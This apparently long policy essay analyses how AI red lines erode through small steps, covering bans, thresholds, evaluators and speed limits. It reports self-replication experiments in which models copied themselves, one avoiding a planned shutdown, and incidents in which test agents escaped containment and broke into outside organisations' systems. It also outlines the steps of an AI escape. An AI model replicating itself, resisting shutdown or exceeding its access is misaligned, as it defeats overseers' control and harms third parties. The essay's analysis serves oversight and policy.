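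The Global Call's version is more practical because it depends on whether people can switch the system off, whatever the system tries to do. An inspector can check whether the operator has a power switch or server controls that the model cannot reach. According to The Future Society, some participants at the Athens Roundtable proposed a related red line, under which developers would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them. That access depends on the model's permissions, which are easier to check than its behaviour. The Future Society's report also notes that a capable model might find a way around the restriction or persuade a person to help it.

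### Do bans on uses resist slicing better?

An advantage of banning a use, rather than limiting capability, is that better models don't erode the ban. A government that may not use AI to give citizens a social score is no closer to breaking that rule with this year's model than with last year's. Cheaper training methods don't weaken the ban either.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, among other practices. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

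Slicing can begin with the exceptions and qualifications in many of the bans. The Act forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police may identify people from recordings afterwards, under looser rules. To prevent someone from adding a brief pause and calling the result a recording, the Act's definition of "real-time" includes limited short delays. But a police force could still argue that a ten-minute delay is too long to count as short, and then that a five-minute delay is too. Another clause bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a supplier might try to avoid the ban by adding one more kind of evidence.

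Governments have nevertheless found it easier to prohibit uses than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, national strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026 in places that host no frontier AI developer, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. It found 127 prohibitions related to general-purpose AI, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans.

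The capability bans also have little in common. On loss of control, ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says that AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and emergency off switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when a developer must not proceed. No two of these share a threshold or trigger, and none of the 127 prohibitions specifies the capability level at which it takes effect.

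The study counts a binding European ban and a paragraph of Emirati guidance as one prohibition each, although their effects are very different. It also leaves out the United States, China and defence, so it can't show how governments limit autonomous weapons. And many dangerous acts are already illegal under laws that don't mention AI. Making a biological weapon, for example, is a crime in most countries whether or not AI was involved.

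Still, the study shows the limits of use bans. A tester can look for a dangerous ability before a model is released, but a government can enforce a use ban only after somebody has used the model that way or been caught preparing to. For a biological attack, that could be far too late. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. Use bans also restrict what people do with a model, so they barely cover an agent that does something nobody asked for.

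The firmest bans are often also the hardest to enforce. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no way of detecting a breach. Across all 127, 56 per cent do not specify who would detect a breach, and the rest mostly rely on companies or agencies to monitor themselves. The percentages imply that only about eight specify an outside monitor. A prober can cross such a ban without anyone finding out, even if it resembles Schelling's rule of "no nuclears" on paper.

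### The self-replication reports

Self-replication appears on almost every list of AI red lines, and in December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed that line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself on the same device. The model then worked without human help, and a trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

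The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. In one failed attempt, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the server that was running its own model.

The same group then tested 32 models (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). This time the system had to gain access to a target device, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of them had about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

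OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of self-replication. The disagreement came largely from what each side tested. The companies tested separate tasks that an escaped model would need to complete, and found that their models failed most of the important ones. Pan and colleagues tested the whole process of making a copy, but under easy conditions, with the model's files available to it, the computer ready, and nobody trying to stop it. The team had to use downloadable models, because a copy of an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI turns the servers off.

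Copying files and starting a program is a fairly ordinary task for an AI agent. To escape a company, an AI would also have to steal its own weights from a protected server, pay for computing power and avoid discovery. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers these steps separately. The best model tested could often rent cloud computers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but models struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would survive attempts to remove them. Both sides could therefore be right, because some models could copy themselves in a laboratory by early 2025, but the evidence did not show that any could sustain itself outside one.

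It is also unclear whether the Fudan experiments crossed the line scientists had drawn in Beijing, which concerned copying without human approval. In the main experiments, a person had asked for the copy. In one test of shutdown avoidance in the first paper, the researchers had instructed the system, through added code, to replicate before being killed. The second paper comes closer to showing a breach, because it reports cases where a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without an explicit instruction.

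Even with a fixed definition, the ability emerged gradually. In the second paper, the success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. A government could consider the red line crossed at the first success, or only when a model succeeds half the time or nearly always. The first success is the obvious threshold, but whether testers see one depends on how many trials they run. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing ten trials in a row.

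No government stopped anything in response to the reports, and the developers could not have recalled the models, which were already on the internet. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities with formal thresholds to a list of research topics. The timing doesn't show that the Fudan results influenced this, and OpenAI could argue that a test which small public models pass is a poor sign of catastrophe. But if that is right, self-replication as usually described was the wrong line to draw, and its replacement would need to describe how well a model survives outside a test, which is again a matter of degree.

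### When agents left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a more serious kind of crossing, in which AI agents being tested left the environments meant to contain them and reached other organisations' computer systems. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that ten of its own test runs produced 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

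These escapes come close to a difference of kind. People can recognise an agent's break-in to a stranger's computer without a benchmark, and a slightly less skilful break-in still counts as one. The boundary is less clear when a test deliberately gives the agent internet access, because the testers then have to specify which sites it may touch and what it may do there.

The crossings were also accidents from the companies' point of view, because neither company had asked its agent to attack an outsider. If regulators excuse every accident, companies have little reason to build better containment. But punishing every disclosed accident gives companies a reason to disclose less, and outsiders may have no other way to learn how an intrusion began.

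The companies responded first, most visibly when OpenAI paused training and began to rewrite its safety framework. European officials took longer. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked companies for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient.

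On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). About five months after the first disclosures, officials had asked questions and prepared a case but had not formally opened one.

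The Commission may also find that the law doesn't cover the incidents. No article of the AI Act says that an agent must stay inside its test environment, so a case would have to rely on more general duties, such as reducing systemic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests outside the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that was supposed to stay in a laboratory but ended up inside another company's computers doesn't clearly fit either category.

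The incidents therefore gave governments a line that most people could recognise but that legislators had not written into law. Legislators could now require developers to report any unauthorised access by an agent under test, without having to agree on how capable the agent was. But such a rule would apply only after containment had failed, and a more capable agent might do lasting damage the first time that happened.

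### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A law can also set its line at the harm itself. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the bill reflected a policy framework it had already published.

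An outcome trigger avoids several problems with measuring AI. It doesn't depend on training compute, so more efficient training can't erode it, and it applies equally to a dangerous model whatever its size. People also agree on what a death is, even when they disagree about what counts as intelligence or autonomy.

The figures have become something of a convention. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American bills it compared all defined catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework behind the leaked draft, from Anthropic (2026), recommends following the definition in California's SB 53. A lawmaker who copies an existing number has less to explain than one who proposes 30 deaths or $600 million, much as Schelling's bargainers tended to settle on round figures. Copying makes agreement easier, but it doesn't show that 50 deaths is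 the right threshold.

The main difficulty is that the government would have to act before any deaths could be counted. The draft defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and specifies the amount of harm but not its probability. Suppose officials think a model has a 2 per cent chance of helping to cause 10,000 deaths. The expected loss is 200 lives, four times the threshold, but the developer could say that disaster is very unlikely and not imminent. If a court accepts a 2 per cent risk for one model, the next developer can ask why 3 per cent is different, and the line comes to depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well.

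The draft also counts only harm from "a single incident", a phrase quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Damage from ten cyberattacks that each did $150 million of harm would total $1.5 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. Lawyers could argue that ten attacks by the same model were one incident, but the wording gives the developer a reason to treat them as separate. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found a similar gap in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, neither of which adds up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold.

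Under the draft, an escape alone would not be enough to block a model. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and no reports suggest that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. To block the model involved, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that something much worse was about to happen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

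Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that some AI mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court later.

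California originally used these figures to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government may intervene. The choice of threshold matters much more there, because planning for disasters that kill more than 50 people may also prevent many smaller ones, but a government that may intervene only above 50 deaths can't act on smaller disasters unless another law allows it.

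## How can a line on a continuous scale be defended?

American stock exchanges enforce limits on a continuous scale. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, they halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt it again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. Nothing special happens to a market at 7 per cent, but the index fell that far on four days in March 2020, and each time trading stopped without anyone having to decide whether 7 per cent was worse than 6.9.

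The exchanges have an easier job than an AI regulator, because everyone can see the index and a 15-minute halt does little harm. But they also measure from a fixed point, respond automatically and don't rely on traders to judge whether the market has crossed the line. An AI limit could use all three features.

### Measuring from a fixed starting point

If the exchanges compared each price with the price a minute earlier, the market could collapse without triggering a halt. Comparing it with the previous day's close has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An index that fell 6 per cent a day for ten days would lose 46 per cent of its value without a halt in trading.

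AI developers create this weakness when they compare each new model only with the one before. Suppose a test of some dangerous ability has a standard error of 5 points, which means that chance typically moves a model's score by about 5 points in either direction. When a developer compares two models, chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

If each model is really 4 points better than the last, the gain is 4 / 7.1, or about 0.6 standard errors. Statisticians usually want a difference of about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance, so the developer can honestly report no significant change each time. If every model is compared with the original instead, the gains add up and eventually become significant.

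| Successor | Gain over the previous model, in standard errors | Gain over the original model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3rd | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 4th | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 0.6 | 2.8 |

These are averages, and any single comparison could come out higher or lower by chance. Comparing the fifth successor with the original would reveal the rise about 80 per cent of the time, while five comparisons between neighbouring models would together have only about a one-in-three chance of raising any alarm.

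A developer can do better by testing the original model 25 times and averaging the results, which cuts the standard error of its score to 1. The third successor's gain is then already 2.4 standard errors. But repeated testing doesn't correct flaws in the test.

The main drawback of a fixed baseline is having to keep an old model and an old test working for years. The test also becomes useless once models score near 100 per cent on it, although scales that link many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly solve this. METR used a fixed baseline when it compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

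### Leaving a margin

A baseline shows how far a model has moved, but not how much further it can safely go. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass advises governments to work out in advance where a series of small losses would threaten a vital interest. He points out that the United States began by wanting free trade on the Mississippi and went on to control New Orleans, annex Florida and eventually drive Spain out of Cuba.

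An AI red line has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for how much models can improve while the defender tests and responds. Suppose a government believes that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. It tests them every six months and needs another three months to act. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow 5.7-fold in those nine months, so the line can be no higher than about 18 hours. If progress speeds up to one doubling every two months, the limit falls to about 4 hours. A margin that was once sufficient can therefore become too small even if nobody moves the line.

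Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, measured in effective compute, but the company replaced it with an informal estimate in 2024. A line drawn at fully automated AI research would have almost no margin, which is one of MIRI's objections to it.

A developer can also keep postponing its response by arguing that the latest test is easier than the real task. Karnofsky suggests ending this argument with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Passing would not prove that the model was dangerous, but no harder test would remain, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. Because a limit eval is slow and expensive, developers would first use cheaper tests, chosen so that a model failing them would almost certainly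 fail the limit eval too.

Another option is to set the line at a number of chips or data centres, which inspectors can count more easily than they can measure intelligence. Counting settles some disputes about measurement, but it doesn't stop drift, since developers need fewer chips each year for the same capability.

Hardware limits can also lead companies to design products that fall just below them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had high computing performance and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The government extended the restrictions to the A800 a year later.

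The usual objection to early lines is that they stop harmless work. Karnofsky takes this seriously and would want the damage a safeguard is expected to prevent to outweigh its downsides, including delays to useful applications. He calls this a high bar. Part of the answer is to match the response to the distance from danger, as the exchanges do. An early line could require only better tests and tighter security, and a later one could require a halt. Developers would then have less reason to fight the early line, and regulators would have less reason to hesitate before enforcing it.

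### Automatic responses and the burden of proof

The parent in Schelling's story loses ground while deciding how to respond. An automatic response removes that delay because the defender has chosen it in advance. It also suits a regulator better than the occasional unpredictable reaction that Schelling suggested, because companies can plan for a predictable one.

A strict limit produces false alarms. On a test with a standard error of 5 points, a model whose true ability is 5 points below the limit will score above it about one time in six. If false alarms are frequent and disruptive, people will abandon the rule. In January 2016 China began halting share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two thresholds were close together in a volatile market, and some investors seem to have rushed to sell before the second halt. Trading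 closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

An automatic response to an AI test should therefore begin with a step that is easy to take and reverse, such as a two-week pause for retesting. AI companies have little experience with automatic responses. Anthropic's original promise to pause was fairly close to one, but the company withdrew it in February 2026, before ever having to keep it.

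A rule must also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the limit is 10 points above the original model's score, and a new model scores 4 points above the original. With a standard error of 7.1 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gain runs from about −10 to 18. Neither the regulator nor the developer can show whether the new model has crossed the limit, so the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

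The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. If the regulator has to prove that a model is over the limit, the developer benefits from vague results, whereas a developer that has to prove its model is under the limit has a reason to test more carefully. Testing both models 25 times would narrow the interval to between about 1 and 7 points, which would clear this model for use.

American drug law already works this way, since a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Patients may wait longer for good drugs as a result. This drawback could be more serious for AI, because a developer can't prove the complete absence of some dangers, such as a hidden tendency to resist shutdown. Requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Anthropic accepted a limited version of the burden of proof in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because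 it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

### Who has to escalate?

Maass advises states to act before a fait accompli, so that the decision to escalate stays with the would-be aggressor. One of his examples is NATO's 2016 decision to station battalions in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. An invader can't take a few miles there without deciding to fight NATO troops. Maass prefers forces that could obstruct an attack to a token force whose main purpose is to guarantee a later response.

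He also advises governments to prepare several punishments short of war, including sanctions and cyber operations, and to watch vulnerable places closely to gain time before a change becomes irreversible.

A government could apply this to AI by requiring data centres to see a permit before they start a very large training run. A developer without a permit would have to break the law openly, or persuade a data centre to do so, before it could present the government with a finished model and dare it to object. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, by contrast, the government would have to take the developer to court over a model that might already exist.

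Maass acknowledges that such measures cost money before anything has gone wrong, and that aggressors tend to use salami tactics where the defender has the least at stake. A government that thinks it has little to lose from the next model may not want to pay for inspectors.

### Outside evaluators

Companies can undermine all these defences if they judge their own results. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outsiders in, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing so.

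Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its first study under this kind of access, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, and that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, on narrower terms.

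OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

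Before either arrangement was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

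METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report partly answers the complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic, since a captive evaluator would probably have kept quiet. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank examiner works for a government that can close the bank, while METR can only publish what Anthropic does not redact. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, adds that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second group check the first group's results and let anyone compare a new model with the original baseline.

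The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, made outside review an industry-wide promise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

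### Speed limits

A limit on how fast AI may improve does not need a natural stopping place. A government would only have to explain why an increase in time horizon from 27 hours to 40 in two months is too fast, not why any particular time horizon should be the limit.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI development without halting training. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. The benefit depends on that research because a speed limit only postpones dangerous abilities.

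Speed is harder to measure than position. On the test with a standard error of 5 points, a regulator that measures a year's progress has a standard error of about 7 points a year. If it measures three months' progress and multiplies by four, the standard error is about 28. The regulator could probably tell 15 points a year from 30 after a full year but not after one quarter, and by the end of the year the company would already have made the extra progress.

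A waiting period avoids this problem because anyone can count days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed this as one way to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Häggström (2026) quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei regards self-improvement as a "broad spectrum", from routine work such as making chips run more efficiently to AI that builds its own successors without humans. To draw a line between those extremes, he suggests that a significantly more capable frontier model should not help improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

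The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait is larger than it looks. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days, a 14-day wait still lets its newest model work on the next one for 46 of those days. With a 90-day wait, the company finishes the next model before the current one can work on it, so it always does its research with a model one or two generations old.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that even if disaster were six model generations away, the waits would add only 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the short wait to pressure from investors. Amodei replies that even a brief delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may extend the delay. Small steps can help people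 defending a limit, since a company that has accepted 14 days will find it awkward to call 21 impossible. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The proposed wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could still avoid it by producing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and arguing that none qualifies. Measuring each model's capabilities against a fixed baseline would close this gap.

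Waiting periods also let unused progress build up. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI does this. For example, if a company moves computing power from capabilities research to safety, it can later move that power back, and progress will jump.

### Approval at each release

By early December 2026, Congress had several bills on these subjects under consideration, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two that go beyond reporting requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

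Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A speed limit that began then would start with models much more capable than today's. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, taking the best public models from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work.

Requiring approval makes the government decide on each slice and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Refusing a permit is much easier than recalling a finished product. But every approval sets a precedent, so the agency would need to compare each application with a fixed standard rather than with the last model it approved.

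An approval rule that applies only at release also misses models a company keeps for its own use, including those it uses to build their successors. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment too, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

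### Changing the rules without eroding them

Rigid lines go out of date, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. But a line that people can easily revise is also easier to erode, as AI companies' changes to their own safety frameworks suggest. OpenAI's proposal for a series of limits on loss, each replacing the one before, carries the same risk.

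One solution is to put a delay between loosening a rule and benefiting from the change. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. Similarly, a looser AI threshold could apply only to models whose training begins after the change, while a tighter one would apply at once. That would have stopped Anthropic from relaxing its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that a company would sometimes have to follow a mistaken rule for several more months.

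Legislators could also write the updates into the law. A compute threshold could fall automatically every year unless an agency published reasons to keep it where it was. The limit would then tighten if nobody acted, instead of weakening as it does now.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree on a common limit may break competition law. A company can decide alone to slow down, but an agreement between rivals to delay better products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

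Amodei had written that some useful coordination was "legally challenging", and had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts who answered a question about the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

There is some reason to be cautious about a shared limit on the pace of AI development, because it could protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be regulating itself.

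A limit set by law largely avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. American law also generally protects rivals that lobby together for a new statute. Until Congress passes one, it is legally safest for each company to set its own limit independently, and a company acting alone has a strong reason to choose 14 days over 90.
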